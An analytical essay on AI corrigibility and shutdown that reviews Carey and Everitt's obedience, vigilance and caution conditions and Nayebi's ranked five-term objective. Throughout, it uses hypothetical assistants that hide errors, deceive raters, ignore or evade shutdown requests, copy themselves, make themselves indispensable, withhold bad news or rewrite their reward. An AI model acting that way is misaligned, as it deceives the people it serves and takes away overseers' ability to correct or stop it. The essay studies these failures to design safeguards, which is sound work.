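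Two examples involve an agent that installs software and a human who rates it by reading a log. In the first, the agent can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. If the rater seldom suspects this, hiding a failure gets better ratings than showing it, and the agent learns to suppress errors. In the second, a successful installation produces no output by default. If the rater is too suspicious of silence, the agent learns to produce long logs that she would rather not read.

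Emmons and colleagues use almost the same setting to show how much the objective matters. Their assistant installs a package on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, she expects −0.5 from running the experiment, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only when the installation worked, which gives her 0.5 on average. An assistant that maximises her true benefit therefore turns on logging, including for errors.

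Later experiments with language models mostly support the concern about ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and Carroll trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues trained shopping assistants on ratings that simulated customers gave straight after the conversation. Satisfaction rose throughout training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One assistant told a customer that two televisions had the resolution she needed when neither did.

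By contrast, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no clear increase in deception from modest-scale training that rewarded outcomes. The base model deceived in 51% of cases when honesty conflicted with its incentives. Fine-tuning for honesty, combined with the outcome reward, lowered the rate to 40%.

Lang and colleagues propose to fix this by modelling what raters can see and believe. In four toy experiments, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the raters' limited view found it in three, one of them by luck. The method can fail even with a perfect model of the rater. If a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed errors, her ratings cannot show how much she minds the suppression, however many she gives. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior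 for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea of treating feedback as a judgement of the behaviour the rater believes she saw, but acknowledges that nobody can model such beliefs precisely in practice.

Other remedies change what raters see or what training rewards. Liang and colleagues show raters a simulated outcome of the purchase before they rate the conversation. The assistant's sales talk doesn't affect that outcome, so raising false hopes no longer earns a higher rating. In their tests, real value and satisfaction rose together. Abdulhai and colleagues found deception in about 26% of dialogue turns across eight models. Training a model to score lower on their measure of false belief cut deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models.

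In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) add a monitor that reads everything the agent did and earns a reward for exposing deception. A separate verifier checks the monitor's accusations. They prove that honesty is the agent's best policy if the verifier is accurate enough and the expected penalty exceeds what the agent gains by looking better than it is. In experiments with small language models, deception fell even when the monitor was less capable than the agent. The method requires a monitor with access to the agent's full record, which the human in the server example did not have.

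## Obedience, vigilance and caution

An assistant can benefit people while disabling its off switch or withholding information from them. Carey and Everitt therefore start with how the assistant and the human should behave around shutdown, and derive the benefit from that. The assistant must obey requests to shut down, the human must make those requests when she should, and shutting down must do no harm. Together these conditions guarantee an expected benefit of at least zero. They also rule out most of the misbehaviour described so far, but the assistant can still withhold information in some cases.

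### The shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt model shutdown as a sequence of five events:

1. The assistant makes a first decision, *D*₁. It might explain its plan, flatter the user or copy itself to another machine.
2. The human makes a request, *H*. She asks for shutdown (*H* = 0) or lets the assistant continue (*H* = 1).
3. The assistant makes a second decision, *D*₂, which is usually whether to comply.
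4. The assistant shuts down (*S* = 0) or keeps running (*S* = 1).
5. The human receives a utility, *U*.

The off-switch game gives the assistant three moves, but this model allows any set of options at *D*₁ and *D*₂. The human may follow any rule for making her request, even a foolish one. The model also separates deciding to comply from shutting down. *S* = 0 means that the assistant and every agent it has built have stopped, so an assistant that has copied itself may decide to comply and still fail to shut down. Conversely, if the human can shut the assistant down herself, her request takes effect whatever the assistant decides.

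The single-request model can also be applied to an assistant that works for months, by treating each moment as a separate shutdown problem in which *D*₂ is the decision at that moment and *D*₁ is everything the assistant decided earlier. Carey and Everitt also expect the single request to be the key to the general problem, because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction.

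### The three conditions

Let *o* be everything the human observes before she makes her request, and let *U*₀ be the utility she would get if something forced the assistant to shut down at the fourth step, with everything before that unchanged.

*Obedience* means that the assistant is certain to shut down if she requests it:

P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1

The expression do(*H* = 0), from the mathematics of causation, means that the request is set to "shut down" regardless of what the human would have asked for. Obedience therefore covers requests that would never normally occur. A weaker condition, *obedience on distribution*, covers only the requests the human actually makes. An assistant that has cut the wire to its off switch is obedient on distribution if its user is never going to press the switch, but it is not obedient. The same is true of the silent assistant in Nayebi's example,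 provided the human would never have asked it to stop, since its action always helps.

*Vigilance* means that she requests shutdown whenever, on the information she has, continuing is worse in expectation than shutting down:

if E[*U* | *o*] < E[*U*₀ | *o*], then *H* = 0

The human may also ask for shutdown when it isn't needed, and a human who asks every time is always vigilant. An assistant *ensures* vigilance if its policy never leads to a lapse.

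*Caution* means that the assistant keeps matters such that shutting it down does no harm on average:

E[*U*₀] ≥ 0

A policy that meets all three conditions is *shutdown instructable*. If it meets the other two but is obedient only on distribution, it is *weakly* shutdown instructable. Both terms describe an assistant paired with a particular human, so an assistant that qualifies with an alert operator might not qualify with a tired one.

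### Why the conditions guarantee a benefit

The proof compares the policy with shutdown, one observation at a time. E[*U* | *o*] is her expected utility given what the assistant will really do, including how it will respond to her request. Suppose that, for some observation, this were lower than E[*U*₀ | *o*]. By vigilance she would ask for shutdown, and by obedience the assistant would shut down. But then *U* and *U*₀ would be the same, so the policy could not be worse than shutdown after all. For every observation, therefore,

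E[*U* | *o*] ≥ E[*U*₀ | *o*]

Her observations come before the shutdown, so forcing a shutdown does not change how likely each of them is. Averaging over them gives

E[*U*] ≥ E[*U*₀] ≥ 0

where the last step is caution.

This proof requires only that the assistant be obedient on distribution, because it concerns only the requests the human makes. Unlike the theorem about the off-switch game, it does not assume that the assistant maximises the human's utility or anything else.

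The three conditions guarantee that an assistant meets the threshold, but not that it achieves the maximum expected benefit. An assistant that always shuts down meets all three as long as shutdown is harmless. Obedience can also rule out the best policy. In the File Deletion Game, the best policy is to run legacy code without asking, which is worth 7/4. The best policy for an obedient assistant is to drop legacy code and ask about modern code, which is worth 5/4. Obeying an overcautious human can also reduce the expected benefit. The human who stopped every bad action and half of the good ones is vigilant, but an obedient assistant has to accept her decisions, which yield 0.35, even though bypassing her would yield 0.4.

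### What goes wrong without each condition

Suppose continuing is equally likely to be worth +2 or −4, the human can see which, and shutdown is worth 0. If all three conditions hold and she asks for shutdown only when she should, she stops the harmful cases and the expected benefit is 1. The table shows what happens when one condition fails. Its last row uses different payoffs, explained below.

| What the assistant does | Condition that fails | Expected benefit |
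|---|---|---|
| Ignores her request | Obedience | −1 |
| Distracts her so that she never makes one | Vigilance | −1 |
| Makes itself indispensable | Caution | −5 |

An assistant that ignores her runs in every case, so its result is the average of +2 and −4, which is −1. An assistant that obeys every request but floods her with messages gets the same result, because she then never makes a request.

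If she still stops a fraction *q* of the harmful cases, the expected benefit is

0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 × (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1

This is positive once she catches more than half of them, so in this example vigilance could fail fairly often before she would be better off without the assistant.

An example for the last row is an assistant that rebuilds a firm's payroll so that nobody else can run it, and then runs it badly. The firm's utility is −5 if the assistant continues and −10 if it is shut down. Even an attentive manager lets it continue because shutdown would be worse, though it would stop if she told it to. The assistant is obedient and the manager is vigilant, yet the firm is worse off than before the assistant arrived. Caution excludes this policy because E[*U*₀], the expected utility under shutdown, is −10.

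Carey and Everitt describe a cautious agent as one that people can always shut down without loss, but their formula only requires this on average. Suppose the payroll assistant traps half of its clients in this way and leaves the other half with a gain of 10 that would survive its shutdown. E[*U*₀] is then zero, so the policy counts as cautious. A stricter condition would require E[*U*₀ | *o*] to be at least zero for every observation *o*, so that no manager who can see her firm's position finds it trapped. The proof would then guarantee a non-negative expected benefit for each observation, as well as on average.

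Caution can also rule out beneficial actions. Suppose a surgical robot's operation is worth +10 if the robot finishes and −20 if it stops halfway. No surgeon would stop it halfway, but caution depends on the effect of shutdown, not its likelihood. E[*U*₀] is −20, so caution forbids the operation.

One remedy is to define shutdown as handing over to a human surgeon. Carey and Everitt lean towards this kind of definition. They say an agent that shuts down should ideally stop influencing the world and return control responsibly, because abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous. But this definition makes obedience harder to check, because an assistant that is allowed to keep acting before it stops has more opportunity to do something other than hand over.

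### Shutting down without a request

Vigilance requires constant supervision, which is often impractical. Carey and Everitt therefore also consider an assistant that works out for itself when to shut down. A policy is *shutdown aligned* if the assistant is certain to shut down whenever E[*U* | *o*] < E[*U*₀ | *o*], whether or not the human asks.

*U* and *U*₀ are equal once the assistant has shut down, so this means that the policy is never worse than shutdown, given what she observes. The first half of the earlier proof shows this for all shutdown instructable policies, so they are all shutdown aligned. The second half shows that any cautious, shutdown aligned policy is beneficial.

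A shutdown aligned assistant may still disobey. For example, the manipulative chatbot gets its users to ask for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. Only obedience rules it out. Its users still count as vigilant. A user who wants to stop asks it to continue, but it is about to shut down anyway, so her request does no harm. If the chatbot manipulated its users and then obeyed them, those who wanted to stop would let it run, and vigilance would fail instead.

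The inverting chatbot depends on being able to predict exactly how its manipulation changes a request. If the manipulation made requests random instead, a user might want the chatbot to stop whatever she asked for, so a shutdown-aligned chatbot would have to shut down every time. It could continue conversations only if it did not manipulate requests. A request to continue would then show that the user wanted to continue, and the chatbot would have to obey a request to stop.

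Carey and Everitt generalise this in a theorem. A shutdown aligned policy is weakly shutdown instructable if

- the assistant does not shut down in every case,
- its second decision settles whether it shuts down,
- it is uncertain about the human's values, so that shutdown might be the better option whenever she requests it or is not vigilant, and
- it is cautious.

Uncertainty has the same role here as in the off-switch game, and it may fade in the same way as the assistant learns.

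The formal version of the uncertainty condition is stronger than this description. If a request or a lapse in vigilance has any chance of occurring, it requires that shutdown might be the better option in every situation the assistant can reach. A shutdown aligned assistant would then have to shut down in all of them, which the first condition rules out. Read literally, the theorem therefore covers only policies under which the human never asks for shutdown. The result described above follows if the condition applies only to situations in which a request or a lapse may have occurred. An assistant that ignored a request in such a situation might be running when it should have stopped, which a shutdown aligned assistant never does.

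### What would happen if she changed her mind

An assistant may serve a person's present wishes well and still leave her with no control over it. Carey and Everitt test for control by asking whether the assistant would obey if she changed her mind. They take the idea from Alexander Turner, who suggested such control as an underlying reason for wanting corrigible systems, and from a comment by Dennis that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve it.

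To make this precise, take a list of alternative humans, each with her own utility function and her own way of making requests. A policy is *non-obstructive* with respect to the list if, for each of them,

E[*U*] ≥ E[*U*₀]

No useful assistant could be non-obstructive for every imaginable human, since one of them might want it off and never say so. Carey and Everitt therefore consider only changes to the human that *preserve vigilance*, meaning that the altered human is vigilant wherever the original was. They prove that an assistant is non-obstructive under all such changes if and only if it is obedient and the original human is vigilant.

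One direction reuses the earlier proof, which needs obedience and vigilance to hold for the new human. Obedience still holds when the human's habits change, because it covers a request in any situation, however unlikely. Changing her utility can't affect whether the assistant shuts down, because her utility comes after the shutdown. Vigilance holds by assumption. The policy is therefore never worse than shutdown for the new human either.

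The proof of the other direction constructs a human for whom the policy is worse than shutdown. If the assistant would ignore a request in some situation, this human makes that request in that situation and loses an amount *α* when the assistant ignores it. A large enough *α* makes the policy worse than shutdown, however rare the situation. If the flaw is a lapse in vigilance, her requests stay the same, and she loses *α* whenever the assistant runs at a moment when she should have stopped it.

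The distracted human illustrates why Carey and Everitt insist on certainty. Suppose she catches 90% of the harmful cases, so that harm gets past her in 5% of all cases. If each such harm is a loss of *α*, the expected benefit is 1 − 0.05*α*. This is 0.8 when *α* is 4, but it turns negative once *α* exceeds 20, and shutdown would then be better. The theorem puts no limit on *α*, so it covers extreme values too. A designer who could cap the possible loss could tolerate a small rate of lapses.

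The chatbot that inverts instructions fails the test. It scores −1 with the user who comes to care only about being obeyed, whereas shutdown scores 0. The test covers this case because that change in her values preserves vigilance.

The equivalence does not depend on caution. The test compares the policy with shutting down now, not with never having installed the assistant. The payroll assistant therefore counts as non-obstructive, since −5 is better than −10, although the firm would have been better off without it.

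### Whether the conditions exclude silence

Carey and Everitt regard threats, deception and withholding information as the main ways a powerful agent might manipulate people to avoid shutdown. They state that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot influence the human in these ways, but their definitions do not support a claim that strong.

Suppose that an action is worth +3 or −1 with equal probability, that only the assistant knows which, and that shutdown is worth 0. The assistant never mentions what it knows. The human expects +1 on average and lets it proceed. All three conditions hold:

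- The assistant is obedient, because it would stop if she asked.
- She is vigilant, because continuing is better than shutdown on the information she has.
- The assistant is cautious, because shutdown costs nothing.

Yet in half of all cases the assistant has not told her about a loss she would have prevented. If it had told her, the expected benefit would have been 1.5 instead of 1.

The claim is stronger when the action looks bad on average. The next table compares the two cases for a human who asks for shutdown only when vigilance requires it.

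| | Action worth +3 or −1 | Action worth +1 or −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Her expectation if the assistant is silent | +1 | −1 |
| How often the assistant runs if it is silent | Always | Never |
| How often it runs if it tells her | Half the time | Half the time |
| Expected benefit of silence | 1 | 0 |
| Expected benefit of telling her | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Silence doubles the assistant's chance of running when the average is positive, but it doesn't help when the average is negative, because a vigilant human who hears nothing will then stop the assistant every time.

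The conditions are stricter about selective silence. Suppose the assistant reports good news and withholds bad news. Silence then means the action is worth −1, and the human is vigilant only if she asks for shutdown. If she doesn't recognise the pattern, she is not vigilant, so the policy is not shutdown instructable.

However, vigilance does not rule out a lie that the assistant tells in every case. If it always promises a gain of 3, the promise carries no information, so the average after hearing it is still +1 and letting the assistant proceed is still the right decision. Vigilance depends on whether her request is right given what she has observed, and she can make the right request while believing something false.

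Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a human can be vigilant however little she knows, since she can always ask for shutdown, and that knowing more about the agent's plans lets her ask less often. They also accept that their conditions permit other kinds of manipulation. An agent could influence the human's mood, her preferences or her instructions about other matters, as long as it does enough good that leaving it running is better than shutting it down.

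In the doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, which reprints the paper, Carey (2024) adds that researchers still need a theory of how to incentivise an AI system to provide all the information an overseer needs to stay vigilant. Such a theory would be valuable, but it would not help in the example, where the human is already vigilant without the bad news.

### A duty to inform

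To close the gap, one can judge her request against what the two of them know together. Let *k* be what the assistant knows when she makes the request. A stricter condition, which might be called *informed vigilance*, is

if E[*U* | *o*, *k*] < E[*U*₀ | *o*, *k*], then *H* = 0

If the action is worth −1, she now has to ask for shutdown. Without the assistant's information, she could be sure of doing so only by asking every time. For the assistant to act in the good cases, it must therefore either tell her about the bad ones or stop without being asked when they arise. This gives it a duty to tell her, before she decides, anything that would make shutdown the better choice when combined with what she already knows. The earlier proof still works with *k* included, so the policy is never worse than shutdown given their combined information.

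This duty is narrower than full disclosure because it excludes facts that would not change the right decision. In the server example, the assistant has no duty to mention the risk to a user who would refuse at random, because the move is still worth making on average. The duty would apply if knowing about the risk let her tell a good move from a bad one. Both results match what maximises her expected benefit. Anyone who thinks she should hear about the risk in either case needs a separate rule about honesty, such as the truthfulness term that Nayebi adds alongside a term for low impact.

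One of Soares and colleagues' conditions is that an agent should have no incentive to get people to press its shutdown button. A duty to report bad news conflicts with this rule, because an assistant that warns its user of a loss is helping to bring about its own shutdown. Thorstad leaves the rule out. He also limits his requirements to specified circumstances, since different behaviour around shutdown may be desirable in different circumstances. The example supports leaving the rule out, because a ban on causing shutdown requests would forbid the warning the user needs.

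### Maximising a reward within the conditions

Carey and Everitt turn their definition into an algorithm. Let *R* be any reward that the designers choose, even a poor proxy for what people want. The algorithm selects the policy with the highest E[*R*] among those that satisfy

- P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1,
- P(the human is vigilant) = 1, and
- E[*U*₀] ≥ 0.

If any policy satisfies these constraints, the algorithm selects one that is shutdown instructable by definition, and therefore beneficial. When shutdown is harmless, the algorithm can select the policy of always shutting down as a last resort. When shutdown causes a loss of 1 whatever the assistant does, as in Nayebi's example of the careless overseer, no policy is cautious, so the algorithm has none to select.

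The chatbot example illustrates the constraints. Its reward is 1 if the conversation continues and 0 if it stops. As before, the conversation is worth +1 to half of the users and −1 to the rest, and shutdown is worth 0.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected benefit | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest, then always continues | 1 | 0 | Obedience |
| Manipulates, then obeys | 1/2 | −1/2 | Vigilance |
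| Manipulates, then inverts | 1/2 | 1/2 | Obedience |
| Is honest, then obeys | 1/2 | 1/2 | None |
| Always shuts down | 0 | 0 | None |

Without constraints, a chatbot that never lets anybody leave gets the highest reward. Its expected benefit is exactly zero, so even requiring the policy to be beneficial would not exclude it. The honest and obedient policy gets the highest reward once the constraints are imposed.

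The algorithm does worse in the silence example. If the reward is 1 for each completed action, silence earns 1 and telling the human earns 1/2. Silence also satisfies every constraint, so the algorithm selects it. Replacing vigilance with informed vigilance would rule out silence.

### The circularity objection

Vigilance and caution both refer to *U*, the human's true utility, which nobody can write down. Carey and Everitt themselves object that if designers had *U*, they could build an assistant that maximises it, which would make instructions unnecessary or much less useful. Instructions might still help if the human's values changed. Carey and Everitt also concede that corrigibility is supposed to protect people against errors in the utility function, so an algorithm that needs the correct one is not a satisfactory solution.

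The objection is serious, but it affects vigilance and caution more than obedience. Suppose the designers supply a wrong *U*, such as the inner satisfaction that led the assistant of Soares and colleagues to drug people. By that measure, letting the assistant continue is good, so people who don't object still count as vigilant, and shutting down an assistant that keeps people drugged and contented may even look harmful. Vigilance and caution then protect nobody. Obedience doesn't refer to *U*, so the assistant would still have to shut down when somebody asked. It would also have to avoid any route on which the off switch didn't work. The faulty machine in Carey's earlier games escaped control by taking such a route. So people would keep a working off switch but could lose the ability to tell when to use it.

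Carey and Everitt reply that several existing methods aim at something close to vigilance and caution without full knowledge of human values. The definitions give those methods a precise target. Carey and Everitt expect some methods to miss it, because guaranteeing vigilance is such a strict requirement, and they think the main task is to find out when a method comes close enough to be safe in practice. This seems a fair defence of the definitions, but the algorithm still has no way to check its own constraints.

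For vigilance, they suggest using AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, or training an agent to spell out the consequences of its plans. Indifference methods might remove the incentive to lie, and interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings, might detect lies. Debate could even do more than vigilance requires. In the silence example, an adviser that knew the action was worth −1 and was arguing against it would have a strong reason to mention the loss.

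Some proposals for making an agent cautious use penalties to steer it towards actions with small or reversible effects. One method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. These methods don't require the human's exact utility function, but the size of an effect is only a rough guide to its importance. For example, deleting one password changes very little in the world but may seriously harm its owner.

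One difficulty specific to obedience is that the assistant needs a concept of shutdown. Cutting the power is enough to shut down a simple machine, but not a system that has delegated work to other agents. Both do(*H* = 0) and *U*₀ also concern what would happen under an intervention, so checking them requires a causal model. Carey's thesis discusses an argument that any agent able to cope with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. But the thesis notes that real systems are not that general, and that whatever a network has learned may be spread over thousands or millions of weights that designers cannot easily read.

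Other designers address only part of the problem. Hudson proposes a way to make an agent with almost any goal accept shutdown. Whether the agent is also vigilant and cautious depends on its goal. If that goal is wrong, the agent may still shut down on request, but the method does not ensure that anyone will know that shutdown is needed.

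## Ranking safety terms above benefit

Carey and Everitt's algorithm restricts the policies an assistant may use to pursue its reward, without changing the reward. A designer can instead build the restrictions into the reward, by rewarding safe behaviour so heavily that no amount of benefit makes up for losing that reward. Nayebi has worked out in detail such an objective with five terms, in order of priority: deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and benefit to the human. An assistant that maximises it waits for the human's decision, however confident it is and however badly she judges.

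### The five terms

In Garber and colleagues' version of the off-switch game, both parties may have private information. The setting here is the same, except that the assistant can also send messages. Every outcome has a benefit between −*B* and *B*.

| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Deference, *U*₁ | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting unasked or for switching itself off |
| Switch access, *U*₂ | Between −1 and 0: minus the change in the probability that the off switch works |
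| Truthfulness, *U*₃ | +1 if every statement the assistant makes is true, −1 if any is false |
| Low impact, *U*₄ | Between −1 and 0: minus the average change in a list of other measures |
| Benefit, *U*₅ | Between −*B* and *B*: the value to the human of what happens |

The switch-access term penalises both increases and decreases in access to the switch. Nayebi intends this, because an assistant rewarded for making its switch ever more accessible might work on that instead of its task. But the term also penalises an assistant for repairing a broken switch, even with permission, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to tend to repair broken safety measures.

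The low-impact term adapts attainable utility preservation, a method that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2020. The designer lists some measures of the state of the world, each between 0 and 1, that the assistant's task gives it no reason to protect. The assistant predicts each measure after its move and again on the assumption that it does nothing. Its impact is the average difference:

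impact = (1/*k*) × Σ |E[*u*ᵢ if it does nothing] − E[*u*ᵢ after its move]|

where *k* is the number of measures. Suppose the list has two entries, whether the off switch works and whether a backup of the user's files exists. A clean-up that leaves the switch alone but has an 80% chance of deleting the only backup changes them by 0 and 0.8. The impact is 0.4, so *U*₄ is −0.4.

In the first version of the paper, Nayebi compared the outcome with the world before the assistant acted. In the newer version, he compares it with what would have happened anyway, so losing a backup that was about to expire no longer counts against the assistant. He also suggests adding a measure of whether the assistant's own values and weights are unchanged.

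### Weights that keep the order

The assistant maximises the weighted sum

α₁*U*₁ + α₂*U*₂ + α₃*U*₃ + α₄*U*₄ + α₅*U*₅

The weights are positive and decrease from α₁ to α₅. They must also satisfy three conditions:

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + *B*α₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + *B*α₅
- α₄ > 2*B*α₅ / |*c*ₘᵢₙ|

Here *c*ₘᵢₙ is the mildest nonzero impact penalty that can occur. Take *B* = 1 and suppose the impact penalty is always either 0 or −1, so *c*ₘᵢₙ = −1. The weights 8, 6, 4, 3 and 1 then qualify, because 8 > 6.5, 4 > 2.5 and 3 > 2.

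The proof works by substitution. Take any policy that sometimes acts unasked or switches itself off, and replace each such move with waiting. Even if waiting comes with a false message, the full impact penalty and the worst possible outcome, it scores

8 + 0 − 4 − 3 − 1 = 0

Even with a true message, no impact and the best possible outcome, the original move scored at most

−8 + 0 + 4 + 0 + 1 = −3

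The replacement therefore gains at least 3, and a policy that one can improve in this way is not optimal. In general the gain is at least 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2*B*α₅, which is positive exactly when the first weight condition holds. The same method deals with lies and with impact:

| Replacement | Lowest score afterwards | Highest score before | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for acting or self-shutdown | 0 | −3 | 3 |
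| Truth for a lie, while waiting | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| No impact for some, while waiting truthfully | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The switch-access weight, α₂, appears in none of the conditions because the proof assumes *U*₂ is zero whenever the assistant waits. This assumption fails if the human approves an action that happens to break the switch. Waiting could then score as low as 8 − 6 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −6, which is below −3, so with these weights deference does not outweigh all the lower-ranked terms combined. Raising α₁ to 10 fixes this.

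### Small impacts

Nayebi calls *c*ₘᵢₙ the smallest negative value that the penalty can take. The proof works only if this means the value nearest zero, not the most negative, because removing even a slight impact has to improve the score. With the weights above, an impact of 0.01 lowers the assistant's score by 0.03, but the resulting benefit might raise it by up to 2. For the penalty to outweigh any such benefit, α₄ has to exceed 200, and the weights ranked above it have to rise too. The full set could be, for example, 304, 203, 202, 201 and 1.

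In the newer version, Nayebi offers two ways round this. One is to round every impact up to a multiple of some fixed step. With a step of 0.1, α₄ need only exceed 20. The other is to ignore impact below a threshold and penalise only the excess, but the excess can be tiny, so the same problem arises just above the threshold.

Whichever method a designer chooses, the weight condition makes the smallest penalty outweigh the whole range of possible benefit. Suppose a useful action is worth +1 and has an impact of 1. If the human approves it, the assistant scores 8 + 4 − 3 + 1 = 10, and if she refuses, it scores 8 + 4 = 12. The assistant therefore has a reason to tell her whichever true things are most likely to make her refuse.

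The assistant's usefulness then depends on which measures are on the list. If the list contains only the off switch and the assistant's own values, the assistant can delete somebody's photographs without penalty. If the list is long, almost any useful work will affect something on it. Nayebi's proofs do not depend on which measures a designer picks, so they do not help with this choice.

### The impossibility result for single rewards

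Nayebi motivates the five terms with a proof that a single reward cannot do the job. He considers an agent that maximises a discounted total of future rewards, in which a reward *t* rounds away counts for γ^*t* of its face value. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The agent's environment has three special features:

- a shutdown action, after which the reward is zero for ever;
- an action that rewrites the reward, permanently replacing it with a constant more than twice as high as any genuine reward;
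- states that people would consider catastrophic but that the reward scores above zero.

He concludes that no single reward meets all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every environment of this kind. Suppose the best genuine reward is 1 per round and γ is 0.9. Honest work then yields at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and shutdown yields nothing. Rewriting the reward to 3 per round yields 30, so the agent rewrites it. If the environment also contains a very large reward that the agent can reach only by causing a catastrophe, the agent causes one.

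In a talk in January 2026, Nayebi described the result as basically a formal version of the paperclip argument, the thought experiment about a machine that wrecks the world because its goal counts only paperclips. The description is fair, and it shows how much the result depends on its assumptions. The catastrophic states cause harm because the reward function scores them wrongly, which the proof assumes. The rewriting action would tempt only an agent that counts the rewritten numbers as real reward, so an agent that judges the future by its present goal would decline it.

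Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, modelled agents that reason in this second way. He showed how to add a safety layer to a utility-maximising agent so that it does not resist when authorised people change its goals. His proofs cover a large set of environments he calls non-hostile, which contain no force strong enough to break the layer. Nayebi's result therefore does not cover every agent with a single utility function.

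The impossibility result also seems to cover Nayebi's own remedy, because in the many-round version of the game the assistant maximises the discounted total of a single number, the sum of the five terms. Nayebi replies that the gaps between the weights make the four safety terms dominate the capped benefit, which avoids the result. This answers the part of the proof in which a large task reward leads the agent through a catastrophe, provided that the low-impact term registers the catastrophe, but it does not answer the part about rewriting. With the weights above, the assistant can earn at most 8 + 4 + 1 = 13 per round. At a discount factor of 0.9, an action that fixed its reward at 27 per round would be worth far more than the penalties for acting unasked and for changing its own values.

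The remedy works because the game he analyses has no rewriting action, and he says designers would hard-code the values in practice. But without that action and the mis-scored catastrophes, the impossibility proof no longer rules out a single reward either, and his weighted sum is a single reward that passes. His result is better evidence against training on task reward alone than against adding rewards together.

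### What deference costs when it is stipulated

In Nayebi's setup, waiting is best because the assistant gets 8 points for it, whereas in the original off-switch game it was best because the human's answer improved the outcome. Nayebi's proof would still hold if the last term counted paperclips instead of benefit, as long as the count was capped. Nayebi has therefore shown that lower-ranked terms cannot overturn a reward for deference, but not that deference follows from maximising benefit.

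One advantage of this ranking is that a reward for waiting doesn't fade as the assistant learns, so the problem of fully updated deference does not arise. *The Oversight Game* highlights that the framework needs no uncertainty about preferences. Another advantage is that giving the user better information can't make the assistant ask less often, whereas it could in Garber and colleagues' examples.

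In the File Deletion Game, the assistant now has to ask every time. It then chooses the true message that brings the user the most benefit, which is to report the type of code, and this earns the highest expected benefit in the game. But the assistant keeps asking even when each question reduces the user's benefit by more than 1/2, the point at which she would be better off if it ran legacy code without asking. It also keeps asking the user who errs 35% of the time, which leaves her worse off by 0.05 per decision.

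Deference outranks benefit by design, so the assistant has to defer however much this inconveniences the user. An assistant that sorts email, for example, has to ask about every message. It also loses 16 points if it switches itself off instead of waiting, so if it finds that its own plan is dangerous, it has to submit the plan to the human rather than drop it. If she approves everything, the plan goes ahead.

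The ranking depends on the cap on benefit. In his talk, Nayebi criticises the older proposal of a fixed penalty for blocking shutdown because an unlimited task reward can outweigh it. His own weights would fail in the same way if the task score exceeded the cap. A score of 20 on some unusual input would give acting unasked a total of −8 + 4 + 20 = 16, against 12 for asking and being refused. Engineers can enforce the cap by clipping the score, which is easier than getting the score right.

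### Silence, doubt and misleading truths

The truthfulness term rules out lies however much good they would do. The assistant that knows of a risk in moving a user's files to a new server can no longer deny the risk, but it can still say nothing about it. The term gives +1 if every statement the assistant makes is true, so an assistant that makes no statements also gets +1.

When staying silent and disclosing the risk score equally on truthfulness, the assistant's choice usually depends on the benefit term. The user who refuses at random when she learns of the risk is better off not knowing, so the assistant stays silent. If the benefit term is a learned proxy, silence can score higher even when it harms her. Nayebi proposes ranking the safety terms above an ordinary reward learned from human feedback. If that reward increases with each completed action, an assistant that could warn the user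 of a loss has a reason not to, because she might refuse.

The term also makes the assistant withhold useful statements that it isn't sure of. The penalty depends on whether a statement is actually true, which the assistant may not know. A statement that is true with probability *q* carries an expected penalty of 2α₃(1 − *q*) compared with silence, or 8(1 − *q*) with the weights above. If a warning would raise the user's expected benefit by 0.5, the assistant gives it only when it is more than 93.75% sure that the warning is true. At 90% the expected penalty is 0.8, so the assistant stays silent.

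The assistant can avoid the penalty by reporting its evidence ("the scan flagged this file") instead of its conclusion, because the term that penalises false statements also lets it describe what it has observed. At 99% certainty, the expected penalty is only 0.08, so the assistant does state its conclusion, and one such warning in a hundred is false. Nayebi's claim that an optimal assistant never says anything false is therefore too strong. His proof relies on replacing only the false statements, which an assistant can't do if it can't tell which ones are false.

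True statements can mislead too. Nayebi replies that the low-impact term blocks misleading truths that lead to irreversible outcomes. This holds when the outcome changes something on the list of measures. One measure he suggests is the chance that somebody presses the off switch within the next step, and he counts any rise or fall caused by the assistant as impact. On that reading, the measure penalises an honest warning as much as a misleading reassurance, since both change whether the person presses the switch. If it is one of two measures, a warning that raises the chance from 0 to 1 incurs a penalty of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, more than the 0.5 the assistant gains in benefit.

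His formula gives a different answer from his explanation. It uses the highest probability of the switch being pressed under any possible behaviour by the people around the assistant. Only blocking the way to the switch lowers that probability; changing someone's mind does not affect it. Under the formula, the assistant is therefore free to warn people, but equally free to mislead them. Neither version of the measure distinguishes warning from misleading.

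### When the assistant learns the terms imperfectly

A real system would have to learn the five terms and would plan imperfectly. Let ε₁ be the largest gap between the learned score and the true one, and ε₂ the amount by which the planner falls short of the best achievable score. Nayebi proves that the probability of a failure (acting unasked, switching itself off, lying or having an impact) is at most

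(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε₂ + 4ε₁)

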